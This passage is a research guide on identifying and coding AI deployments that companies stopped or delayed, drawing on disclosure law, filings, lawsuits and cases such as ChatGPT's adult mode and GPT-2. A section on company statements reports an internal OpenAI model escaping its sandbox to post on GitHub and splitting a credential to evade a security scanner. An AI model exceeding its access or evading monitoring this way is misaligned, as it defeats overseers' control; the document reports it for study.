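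Within days of the report, Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the promise had been mutual. But it did not release them from the confidentiality clause, which matters more for averted deployments. Former staff could now say that OpenAI was careless about safety, for example, but they still could not freely describe a model that it had decided not to release.

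Whistleblower laws override confidentiality agreements in certain cases. American securities rules, for instance, forbid companies to use these agreements to stop someone reporting a possible violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended clear protection for whistleblowers in AI companies, and listed testing before deployment among the areas where the public knows too little. California adopted such protection later that year in SB 53, its law on the most capable AI models. SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees who work on serious safety risks for telling the authorities or a manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public or a breach of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report such concerns internally.

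An employee whose objection stopped a release has no danger or breach to report, because the release did not happen and the company behaved well. If she told a reporter anyway, she would be breaking her contract without the protection that a colleague reporting a danger or breach might have. SB 53 also covers only employees of companies that develop the largest models, so it would not help a nurse who advises a hospital-software firm.

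Even people with legal protection can have reasons to stay quiet. Senator Grassley, who co-chairs the Senate's Whistleblower Protection Caucus, wrote to Meta to ask about allegations that it was still retaliating against whistleblowers (Grassley, 2026). He also quoted a speaker in a recorded question-and-answer session, who said that a leak was more likely to discourage the company from changing course than to prompt it to. Employees who have heard these allegations may well decide that telling an old story about a cancelled product isn't worth the risk.

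### What companies must report

A reporting duty could make up for some of this missing information, because it would not depend on anyone's willingness to talk. The main laws on advanced AI create such duties, but nearly all of these apply only when a system is released or harm occurs. The table shows the law as of December 2026.

| Law | What triggers the duty | Who receives the report | Is it public? | What a model cancelled before release would trigger |
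|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Release of a new frontier model | Anyone, on the developer's website | Yes | Nothing |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No, but anonymised yearly summaries begin in 2027 | A report only if such an incident had also occurred |
| SB 53 | Internal use by a large developer | The same office | No | Possibly a mention in a periodic summary of risks |
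| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | Release, or a safety incident | The public for a release; a state office for an incident | Release documents are | Nothing in 2026 |
| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models, since August 2025 | Training that crosses a computing threshold, or is going to | The European Commission | The Commission publishes a list of models | Possibly a notification, if the company planned a release in the EU |
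| EU AI Act, the same models | A serious incident | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | No | Nothing, unless the model caused harm during development |
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Release in the EU | The AI Office | Mostly not; companies publish a summary where necessary | Nothing, unless the company had already sent its report |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, not yet applicable | A serious incident after release | Market surveillance authorities | No | Nothing |

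SB 53's reporting duty on internal use comes closest to covering an averted deployment. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. If OpenAI used GPT-6.1 Astra internally after cancelling its release, the model could appear in one of these summaries. But the summary is about the risk of internal use, so it need not mention that OpenAI had planned a release or that anyone had objected to it, and the public cannot read it. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. An objection that a hiring tool discriminates against women would fall outside that definition.

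SB 53's incident-reporting rule could cover some events that lead to a decision to stop. Most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, but one requires only that a model deceive its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The near miss of September 2026, in which OpenAI's offline research model reached a public chatbot, might qualify if the model had used deception. OpenAI would then have to report the near miss to the state within 15 days, but it would not have to report a decision to cancel a release because of it.

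In the EU, a company may have to notify the Commission about a model before releasing it, because the duty depends on the computing power used in training. A notification shows that a large model exists or soon will. If the model never reaches the market, an official could notice, but would not learn why. It is also debatable whether the duty still applies once a company has dropped its plan to release the model in the EU, since the AI Act generally defines a provider as someone who puts a model on the market.

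The Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, calls for a report on each model's risks and safeguards by the time the model enters the market. A company that cancels a model early enough never has to send this report, but if it cancels at the last moment, the AI Office may already have a detailed report on a model that the public doesn't know about.

The hospital tool would be far too small to fall under any of the frontier rules. The EU classes software for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, and once those rules apply, the tool's maker would have to report serious incidents. But that requirement only covers incidents involving a tool in use, so it would not apply to a decision to stop the tool before deployment.

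These laws reasonably focus on release and harm, because their purpose is to protect people from systems that can reach them. Bommasani and colleagues likewise describe their proposed system for reporting adverse events as a way to monitor AI after deployment. They also mention bills in Illinois and New York under which developers would instead publish their safety procedures and undergo yearly outside audits. An auditor who examined how a company applied its procedures might come across a cancelled model, but whether anyone else heard about it would depend on what the auditor had to publish.

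### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed on American stock markets must also describe in their SEC filings any material risk, meaning one that a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. This duty is not specific to AI, but in principle a company would have to tell investors about a cancelled AI product if it mattered enough to the business.

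In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) examined how well this duty works for AI systems that did cause harm. They collected 9,001 incidents from the three databases described earlier and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, the company involved had filed both before and after the incident. They sorted the incidents into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security weaknesses, and checked whether the filings mentioned the same type.

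In 950 cases, half of the total, the company did not mention the type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. It mentioned the risk both times in 845 cases, only afterwards in 99, and only beforehand in 7. For example, Alphabet, Google's parent company, had two incidents in November 2024. Its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet warned of in its filings before and after. Changes to its search algorithms also cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%, but Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in either filing.

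This test is generous because a company passes it by warning generally about the type of harm, even if it doesn't mention the incident. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues also tried broader categories, but 26% of incidents still had no match even when a filing that disclosed any harm from AI counted as one.

The gaps in disclosure depend on who suffers the harm. Companies failed to disclose the type of risk in 33% of cases where a system malfunctioned, made errors or came under attack, but in 98% of cases of damage to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose harms that could cost them money through lawsuits, fines or lost sales. This is an interpretation, because they couldn't observe those costs directly, but it fits the legal definition of a material risk. The share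 of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

The study can't show how often companies disclose averted deployments, because every case in it began with an incident. It does show that companies say little about specific events in mandatory filings, even when the events are already public. A deployment stopped before it hurt anyone seems even less likely to appear. Companies might instead be more willing to disclose a careful decision than an embarrassing incident, since it makes them look good, and some of the known cases did come from their own announcements. But they can publish a flattering story in a blog post without having a lawyer approve it for the SEC. If a company does report a cancellation in a filing, it will usually do so because of the lost revenue, and it can explain the loss without naming the person who objected.

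The study also left out many of the most relevant companies because they were not publicly traded. OpenAI, for example, was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC.

### Why harm brings internal files to light

When a company doesn't want to share its internal arguments, outsiders see them mainly through lawsuits. In discovery, the stage before an American trial, each side has to give the other the relevant documents it holds. Some of these become public when lawyers file them in court or read them to a jury.

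New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta over the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram made some staff objections public. In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal messages in the court file about Meta's AI companions, chatbots that play a character and can hold romantic conversations. Members of Meta's safety staff had warned that the companions could engage in sexual role-play and had objected to romantic versions involving minors. According to the documents, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wanted looser restrictions than some of his staff did, and Meta released companions that minors could use. The staff's objections appear to have been overruled, at least in part. Meta said that the state had selected documents to give a false picture, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to keep explicit companions away from younger users.

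If Meta had followed the advice completely, the same people would have written much the same messages, but New Mexico would have had less to sue over and less reason to ask for them. In federal court, a plaintiff generally has to show a concrete injury before a case can proceed to discovery. Lawyers can still find a heeded objection by accident, for instance when they investigate a harmful product and find an earlier version that the company abandoned, but court files will contain far more objections that failed than objections that worked.

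Law360's *'News To Me'* describes an August 2026 trial in the related federal litigation. Lawyers for several states told the head of Instagram that in-house counsel had removed data from a presentation on teenagers' safety before he saw it, to reduce his "litigation exposure risk". He answered that this was all news to him. If his answer is accurate, an executive can make a decision without knowing that his staff had found a problem, and even an honest account from him would then omit the problem.

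Former employees can fill some of these gaps as witnesses. In the same month, Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to let Meta use privilege to broadly block a former researcher from testifying that company lawyers had interfered with his work. According to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026), she separated legal advice, which is privileged, from business advice, which is not. She also questioned whether the researcher's work was relevant to the case. Relevance would be even harder to show for a witness testifying about a product that never reached users.

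### Good reasons for confidentiality

Some of this secrecy is justified. If a company holds back a model because the model is good at breaking into computer systems, a full explanation might reveal the flaws it found to attackers before anyone has fixed them. That risk usually falls as the flaws are fixed, so it is a better reason to delay publication than to withhold the explanation permanently.

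Protecting trade secrets is a longer-lasting reason not to disclose. Disclosing a cancelled product can reveal what a company is researching and which approaches failed, which would help its rivals. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they publish, but they must explain in general terms what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. A similar rule would suit reports on stopped systems, since a company can usually say that it cancelled a chatbot over a risk to children without describing how the chatbot works.

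The people who object may also need protection, which is harder to arrange. In a team of twelve, colleagues will know who raised the problem even if a report leaves out the name. Some people object only because they expect the matter to stay inside the company, and they might say less if every successful objection led to a public document. Managers may also change their behaviour, for example by discussing risks aloud instead of in writing, which would leave researchers with a worse record. A company with thousands of employees could report, without exposing anyone, that it had stopped four releases in a year, but at a firm of fifty people the number alone might identify the objector.

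## How to read the reason a company gives

Suppose the company making the hospital triage tool does explain its delay. It is weighing the nurse's warning about chest pain, a repair that the engineers expect to take four months and cost £200,000, and a large customer's request for a different product. The company could truthfully say that it is improving quality, controlling costs, waiting for a better moment or protecting patients.

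A company's reasons for a delay are hard to separate when they depend on each other. If a company delays a tool because of a dangerous flaw that is slow to repair, both the danger and the repair time caused the delay. The company would have released the tool on time if the repair had taken an afternoon, or without a repair if the flaw had been harmless. It can therefore accurately cite the repair time and leave out the objection that the tool was dangerous, so a researcher has to ask what else was true at the time as well as whether the company lied.

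### The Alpaca demo

In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University built a small language model called Alpaca for less than $600 by further training Meta's LLaMA model on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. They released it on 13 March with a public demo. On 21 March they shut the demo down, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). This was a withdrawal rather than an averted deployment, but the case is useful because both the criticism and the explanation for the shutdown are public.

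In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) gave three reasons in one sentence for ending their demo. They wrote that they had mostly achieved their goal of sharing the research accessibly, and they also cited "the hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters". They did not rank these reasons or describe what the filters had let through.

Reporters focused instead on Alpaca making things up. The headline of AI Business' *That Was Fast* gave hallucination as the cause, directly above a line quoting the team on costs and filters. These are different problems, because a content filter is meant to block harmful text and would not catch a wrong answer about the capital of Tanzania, one of Alpaca's known mistakes. The team had also admitted at launch that the model gave false answers and would write misinformation, as *Stanford Alpaca* (2023) points out. A flaw that the team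 knew about on 13 March and accepted does not by itself explain why the demo ended eight days later, unless it turned out to be much worse in public use.

The filters are a better candidate, since the team could only find out how well they worked with public users by opening the chatbot to the public. According to Gizmodo, the researchers had installed a filter and a watermark to reduce the risk of harmful content, spam, fraud and disinformation. But the hosting bill could also have surprised them. The code and training data stayed online. The researchers may have been worried about running a public chatbot and not about other people copying their method, but they may equally have left the code up because it was cheap to host.

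A coder working from the headline would record misinformation as the only cause, while one working from the statement would record cost, weak safeguards and the project's completion. The last reason does not clearly fit any of Chappidi and Singh's six categories, which describe things that go wrong.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults starting in December. A few hours earlier, OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts on mental health and technology. The council's role was to advise the company and pose questions, according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), so it had no stated power to stop a release.

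The launch of OpenAI's "adult mode" slipped to the first quarter of 2026. The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back 'Adult Mode' Rollout* cites a report that Altman sent staff a "code red" memo in December, telling teams to prioritize ChatGPT's core features until the end of that quarter.

The main account of the objections is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*. Council members had already expressed strong reservations when OpenAI told them it was going ahead anyway. At a meeting in January they were unanimous and furious. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would gain access. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". Staff had also listed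 risks in internal documents, including compulsive use and a drift towards more extreme content.

In early March OpenAI postponed the launch without setting a new date. A spokesperson said the company wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users right now", such as gains in intelligence and personalisation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*. The spokesperson added that OpenAI still believed in treating adults like adults, but that "getting the experience right will take more time". The Journal's unnamed sources said internal concerns and technical challenges also contributed to the delay.

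Both accounts are credible. The memo supports the product explanation because Altman wrote it for staff before the January meeting. But that explanation cannot be complete, since OpenAI was still telling its advisers in January that adult mode would go ahead. The advisers' objection cannot be the full explanation either, because it did not change the plan when they made it.

The phrase about getting the experience right could also refer to a safety problem. OpenAI planned to keep minors out with software that guesses a user's age, which at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate across all of them would have let in about 12 million. Depending on their job, people could describe this as an unfinished feature or a danger to children.

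On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. The company now gave a different reason, saying it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. This is close to what the advisers had warned about, but OpenAI did not credit them. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) summarises the other reasons in the Financial Times report. Some employees doubted that the feature served the company's mission. Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

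The investors complained about reputation and profit, so their complaint does not count as an internal objection, but it may have mattered more than the internal objections did. OpenAI also closed Sora, its video app, in the same week. TechSpot describes both decisions as part of a move towards business customers and away from what the company called "side quests". Sora's closure makes the product explanation more believable, since OpenAI was cutting other consumer products at the time.

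Some details changed as other outlets retold the story. In the Journal's article, the company gave the product reason, and unnamed people reported the internal concerns. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* attributes both to the company. It also says that the council voted, whereas the Journal described only a meeting at which everyone agreed. A coder who read only The Decoder's summary would wrongly record that OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the objections in early March.

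### "Business reasons" in drug development

Researchers have more experience with this problem in medicine, where the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov asks for a short explanation whenever a trial stops early. *Phase II and phase III failures* (Harrison, 2016) covers 218 drug projects that failed from 2013 to 2015, between the second phase of human trials and the application for approval. The reason was public for 174 of them. Harrison classified 52% of these as failures of efficacy, meaning the drug did not work well enough, and 24% as failures of safety. The other 24% had business reasons (strategic, commercial or operational).

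A business reason can be the real one, for example when two companies merge and drop one of two similar drugs. But it can also conceal a medical result. If a drug works no better than a cheaper rival, the company can call this weak efficacy or a poor market. If a drug occasionally damages the liver, regulators might approve it with a prominent warning. The company might then give it up because it forecasts low sales, but the forecast is low because few doctors would prescribe a drug with that side effect.

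Harrison's figures show how much these hidden reasons could matter. Companies cited safety in about 42 projects and business in another 42, and gave no public reason for 44. If safety played no part in the business and unexplained cases, it contributed to 42 of the 218 failures, or 19%. If it played a part in all of them, the figure is 128, or 59%. The true share is probably well inside this range, but we can't narrow it using the stated reasons. The upper figure also assumes that safety played no part in the projects that companies stopped for lack of efficacy.

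A company must choose a measure of success for a drug trial before the trial begins, so outsiders can sometimes compare the company's stated reason with the result. Few cancelled AI systems have a measure of success that outsiders can see.

### When safety is the flattering reason

A researcher who has learned to distrust product explanations can easily make the opposite mistake of believing every safety explanation. Suppose the triage tool is nine months late, less accurate than an experienced nurse and too expensive for most hospitals. If the company announces that it is holding the tool back to protect patients, the company will seem responsible, and people may assume the tool works. The nurse's objection could be genuine without having affected the company's decision.

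OpenAI faced a suspicion of this kind in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. It released only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. Some newspapers described the model as too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the model and spreading fear while making it harder for other scientists to reproduce the work. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in a blog post that GPT-2 was much like what other researchers were building, in which case withholding it would achieve little. The critics thought OpenAI was exaggerating a danger and getting attention for it, rather than covering up a failed product, since GPT-2 was not for sale.

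OpenAI had answered part of this in its announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019). It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that others could reproduce the model, and said the delay would give researchers time to discuss the consequences. The company pointed to its April 2018 charter, in which it had predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. It then released larger versions in stages and the full model in November 2019, when it reported seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

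The charter is good evidence that OpenAI did not invent its policy just for the launch of GPT-2. It doesn't settle whether OpenAI also wanted publicity, because a company can sincerely believe in a danger and still enjoy the headlines. The critics could take the lack of misuse as proof that the fear was overblown, while OpenAI could say that a gradual release had allowed it to check for misuse.

Companies may be especially likely to mention harm when answering public criticism. Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems that Johnson and colleagues studied. Relatively few gave a public reason, and those who did often named harm as one of the main ones. Johnson and colleagues suspected that the public sources left out other reasons, such as pressure from shareholders or poor financial projections. The critics in these cases were complaining about harm, so an owner who wanted to end the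 dispute had good reason to mention it too.

Outsiders can also supply a safety motive that the company never claimed. One database, the OECD's monitor, has an entry on adult mode with a software-written summary, *OpenAI Halts Launch of Explicit Content Chatbot Amid Risk Concerns* (2026). The summary attributes the decision to concerns among employees and investors about social and reputational risks, and states that OpenAI decided "to avoid possible harm before any incidents occurred". It omits the competing priorities and the trouble with training. Someone who counted cases from such summaries would record this as a clear safety decision, although the evidence shows mixed reasons.

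To check a safety explanation, a researcher needs the information the company would use to defend a commercial decision, such as how the system performed against the company's own targets, what it cost to run, and whether the launch was already late when the objection arrived. In a current example, CBS News reported the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra as a safety decision. That may be the whole truth, but safety test results alone could not rule out that the model was also disappointing or expensive.

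### How to code a case

Coding means sorting what the sources report into fixed categories so that cases can be compared. The most important precaution is to record three kinds of evidence in separate fields. The first field is for the company's stated reason, copied word for word with its date, because companies sometimes change their explanation. The second is for reasons that insiders gave, with how many people gave them, what their jobs were and whether they took part in the decision. The third is for documents from the time, such as memos, test reports and minutes. Coders should use the original article or document wherever they can, since a summary may mix the three kinds of evidence together.

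Each field can hold several causes. Chappidi and Singh's categories are a reasonable starting list, but a study of averted deployments also needs separate codes for internal objections and investor pressure. Their stakeholders include employees, users, experts and activists, but not investors. A third new code, "purpose achieved", would cover cases like Alpaca.

For each cause, the coder enters "yes", "no" or "unknown". The coder enters "no" if the source is complete and does not mention the cause, as with the full text of a company statement, and "unknown" if nobody outside the company has seen the minutes. Coders tend to dislike "unknown" because it makes a table look unfinished, but leaving it out distorts the results. If Harrison had ignored the 44 unexplained failures, a reader might have thought safety was the known reason for 24% of all failures, when it was 19%.

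Two people should code every case without seeing each other's answers. They can calculate how often they agree, correcting for the agreement that chance would produce. Suppose they decide whether safety was a stated reason in 50 cases. Each answers "yes" in 30, and they agree in 40, which is 80%. If they had answered at random at the same rates, they would have agreed in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so 0.58 suggests that some of the coding instructions are unclear. The coders should discuss their disagreements and rewrite the unclear rules, but they should report the score from before the discussion.

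The table below codes adult mode as two decisions, because OpenAI gave a different reason each time.

| Field | Delay, early March 2026 | Indefinite hold, late March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Postponed; OpenAI still planned to release it | Postponed with no date; release undecided |
| Stated reason | Higher-priority work; more time to get the experience right | Long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment |
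| Reasons from insiders | Internal concerns and technical challenges, in addition to the stated reason | Employees' doubts about the mission; investors' doubts about risk and profit; difficulty training the models |
| Documents of the time | December memo putting core features first; undated staff documents listing risks | Unknown |
| Internal objection before the decision? | Yes, from the council and staff | Yes, from the council and staff |
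| Other product priorities a cause? | Stated: yes. Insiders: yes, by implication. Documents: yes | Stated: no. Insiders: unknown. Documents: unknown |
| Ethical concerns a cause? | Stated: no. Insiders: yes. Documents: unknown | Stated: yes. Insiders: yes. Documents: unknown |
| Technical difficulties a cause? | Stated: coders may disagree. Insiders: yes. Documents: unknown | Stated: no. Insiders: yes. Documents: unknown |
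| Investor pressure a cause? | Stated: no. Insiders: unknown. Documents: unknown | Stated: no. Insiders: yes. Documents: unknown |
| Did the objection cause the stop? | Unknown | Unknown |

Some of these entries required judgement. The staff documents show that employees identified ethical risks, but not that managers delayed the launch because of them, so the entry for documents is "unknown". In a financial document from the week of the indefinite hold, OpenAI told investors that lawsuits over users' deaths were among the main risks to its business. That makes legal risk a plausible cause, but no public source connects the document to adult mode, so it has no row of its own.

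Two careful coders would probably disagree about the sentence on getting the experience right. One could read it as an admission of technical problems, and the other as a polite way to announce a delay. They could settle this by coding vague phrases as "unknown" unless the company explains them, provided they apply the same rule to every company.

Adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). If OpenAI releases it, the release date goes in the field for later events. For now the case belongs in the data as a possible averted deployment, with a documented objection and an unknown cause.

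## Where to find traces: documents, leaks and interviews

Adult mode was easy to code because several newspapers had already covered it. Usually, a researcher first has to discover that an organisation planned a release. They can start by listing what the organisation led people to expect, such as launch dates, product names and version numbers, and comparing the list with what it released. A skipped version number is a reason to look further, and so is a name that disappears from a website, as Claude 3.5 Opus did. The Internet Archive, a library of old web pages, lets a researcher check what a company was promising in a given month.

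Researchers cannot use this comparison to find systems that nobody announced. For those, they have to work through the sources below, which are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to search.

| Source | What it can show | Cases it favours | Usual delay after the stop | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company statements and system cards | The company's own account, sometimes with test results | Stops that make the company look careful | Days to months | A model OpenAI withdrew from its own staff |
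| Reports of review programmes | That a review panel exists and how busy it is | Large firms with formal panels | Up to about 16 months | Microsoft's voice-copying software |
| Research papers | That a system existed and how well it worked | Systems that worked well enough to publish | Often none | Google's image generator Imagen |
| Press investigations | Who objected and what they argued | Famous companies | Days to years | A lending project at Google |
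| Freedom-of-information requests | Internal documents of public bodies | Government pilots | Months to years | Prototypes for the British welfare system |
| Court exhibits | Messages from the time and sworn testimony | Disputes, and products that did harm | Years | Emails between OpenAI's founders |
| Interviews | The order of events, and unwritten arguments | People who have left, or who come out of the story well | Months to years | Anthropic's first Claude |

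### Company statements and system cards

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, described a model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had given it to a limited number of staff. The model was told to post some results only on Slack, the company's chat system. Instead, it spent an hour finding a hole in the software that kept it off the internet, then posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Another time, it split a login credential in two so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then let staff use the model again.

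OpenAI's account is unusually detailed, but the company published it several weeks after staff had regained access to the model. OpenAI did not say when the pause began or who asked for it. It also mentioned no plan for a public release of that version, so the case is best recorded as a withdrawal from internal deployment.

A researcher can date part of the story without OpenAI's help. The GitHub post was submission 287 to a public project, and GitHub shows the date of every submission. Other participants copied the method before OpenAI closed the submission, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. Few stops leave traces on a site that the company does not control, but such traces are worth checking for.

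Companies can be slower to announce the end of a pause than its start. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after the near miss of 20 September 2026, and the pause was public by the end of the month. On 23 October the company said that training had resumed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). But Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, after 11 days. A researcher who used the announcement date as the restart date would record a pause of 33 days, three times as long.

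OpenAI discussed the episode again on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Chinese summary, ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, also gives the length of the pause as 11 days. The two figures agree, but both probably come from OpenAI, so the match shows only that the outlets copied the number correctly. The November statement also covers GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Brazilian report, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had postponed the model to have more time to meet its safety criteria, whereas Bloomberg had written a day earlier that the company scrapped it. "Postponed" reflects better on OpenAI and is easier to defend once a successor is on sale. But Exame was paraphrasing in Portuguese, so a researcher should check OpenAI's English before drawing conclusions from the word.

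Statements like these tend to attribute a stop to an event or a test result. In the July account, the reason was the model's behaviour. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might reach the Critical threshold. Someone presumably argued for caution each time, but readers learn nothing about that person, so company statements are better for finding stops than for finding objections.

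A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 reports that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early version and advised Anthropic not to release it, even internally. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. Apollo was acting as an adviser, so its advice counts as an internal objection. But Anthropic may not have averted a deployment, because developers make many early versions that they never intend to release. System cards are also unlikely to cover cancelled models, since a company usually has no reason to publish a card for a model it cancels.

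News summaries of company statements can contain leads that need checking. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, quotes Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as saying that no safety incident had caused the delay. UNN also reports that Anthropic had postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and recently suspended public releases of new ones. Either would be closer to an averted deployment than a delay in training is, but UNN gives no source for either claim. Amodei's essay is public and a little over 4,000 words long, so a researcher should read it before recording either one.

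### Review programmes and research papers

Some companies send risky projects to a standing panel and publish reports about its work. Microsoft's panel for "sensitive uses" reviews systems that could, for example, injure people or deny them important services. In its first *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, from May 2024, Microsoft wrote that staff had submitted more than 900 cases since 2019, about 300 of them in 2023. Researchers cannot tell from these numbers how many products the panel stopped. The report covers a calendar year, so a decision from January 2023 became public 16 months later, if Microsoft chose to mention it.

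The totals are still useful for planning interviews. A panel that handles 300 cases a year must have staff, forms and minutes, and it probably turned down or restricted some proposals. A researcher can ask the company for the number of refusals, even if it won't name the products.

Research papers can reveal a system that outsiders have never been able to use. In May 2022 Google researchers published a paper on Imagen, which made realistic pictures from written descriptions. They wrote that they had decided not to release the code or a public demo, because people could misuse it and because the training data contained social biases and offensive material. They disclosed this decision almost as soon as they made it. But the paper does not show that Google had planned a public release, and researchers often publish without offering a product. Google later released versions of Imagen, so this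 was at most a postponement.

Scientific results can also reveal that an unreleased model exists. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, and Exame reports that two groups of specialists in computer-checked mathematics had verified it. Anthropic might have been holding that version back as too dangerous, or might not have finished it, and the proof gives researchers a good reason to ask which.

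### Public bodies and courts

Freedom-of-information laws let anyone request documents from a public body. In January 2025 the Guardian used answers to such requests to report that the British government had dropped or not taken forward at least half a dozen AI prototypes for the welfare system. One, A-cubed, was meant to help job-centre staff steer people into work, and another, Aigent, was meant to speed up disability payments. Officials said it was hard to make such systems reliable, test them thoroughly and extend them to more users. These difficulties are not objections about harm, so the prototypes belong in the data as possible averted deployments with no known objection.

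It helps to make two requests, the first for a dated list of AI pilots that the body closed and the second for specific documents about each one, such as the closing report and the data protection impact assessment. British law requires this assessment before an organisation uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. Officials write it before launch, so it can show what worried them before they knew how the project would end. British bodies normally have 20 working days to answer, but they can refuse to release frank internal advice if they judge that disclosure would do more harm than good. The laws don't cover private companies, but a regulator may release its correspondence with a company.

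Court exhibits are often the best documents available, because people wrote them without a researcher or a jury in mind. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company for abandoning its non-profit mission. A jury rejected the case because he had sued too late, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The verdict does not affect whether the exhibits are genuine or useful.

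In a January 2016 email, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, wrote that the organisation should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and Musk agreed. OpenAI published the email in March 2024 to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit. The email shows that OpenAI's leaders were discussing secrecy more than two years before the 2018 charter that they cited when they withheld GPT-2. It isn't about a particular release, so it does not reveal an averted deployment.

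California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, may produce new exhibits. The state's attorney general alleges 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. His lawyers will look for warnings that OpenAI ignored, but OpenAI may want to show the court any that it acted on, so a researcher should read the defence's exhibits as closely as the state's.

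### Projects that Google, Microsoft and IBM turned down

Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (September 2021) revealed several decisions by ethics committees at three technology companies. The reporters interviewed the companies' ethics chiefs, who had sat on the committees or managed the reviews.

In September 2020, a financial firm asked Google's cloud business to help it decide whom to lend to. Google expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. In October, a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project, because a system that learned from past lending could repeat discrimination against people of colour and other groups. It also told the sales team to skip all deals involving creditworthiness until research on bias had improved. The public learned of the vote 11 months later.

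A separate panel of Google executives and engineers blocked new features for reading people's emotions, partly because facial expressions mean different things in different cultures. Early in the pandemic, IBM's ethics board turned down a client who wanted face recognition adapted to spot fevers and face coverings. The board concluded that manual checks would suffice and intrude less on privacy.

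Microsoft's case best fits the definition of an averted deployment. The company had software that could copy a person's voice from a short sample, and its sensitive-uses panel debated the ethics for more than two years. Microsoft released the software in full in February 2021, but with conditions. For instance, it had to verify that the person whose voice was copied had consented, and a trained team had to approve each purchase. The release was therefore later and narrower than it could have been, although we don't know what Microsoft had originally planned. The Google lending project and the IBM request are weaker cases because both companies rejected a client's proposal before there was a system to release.

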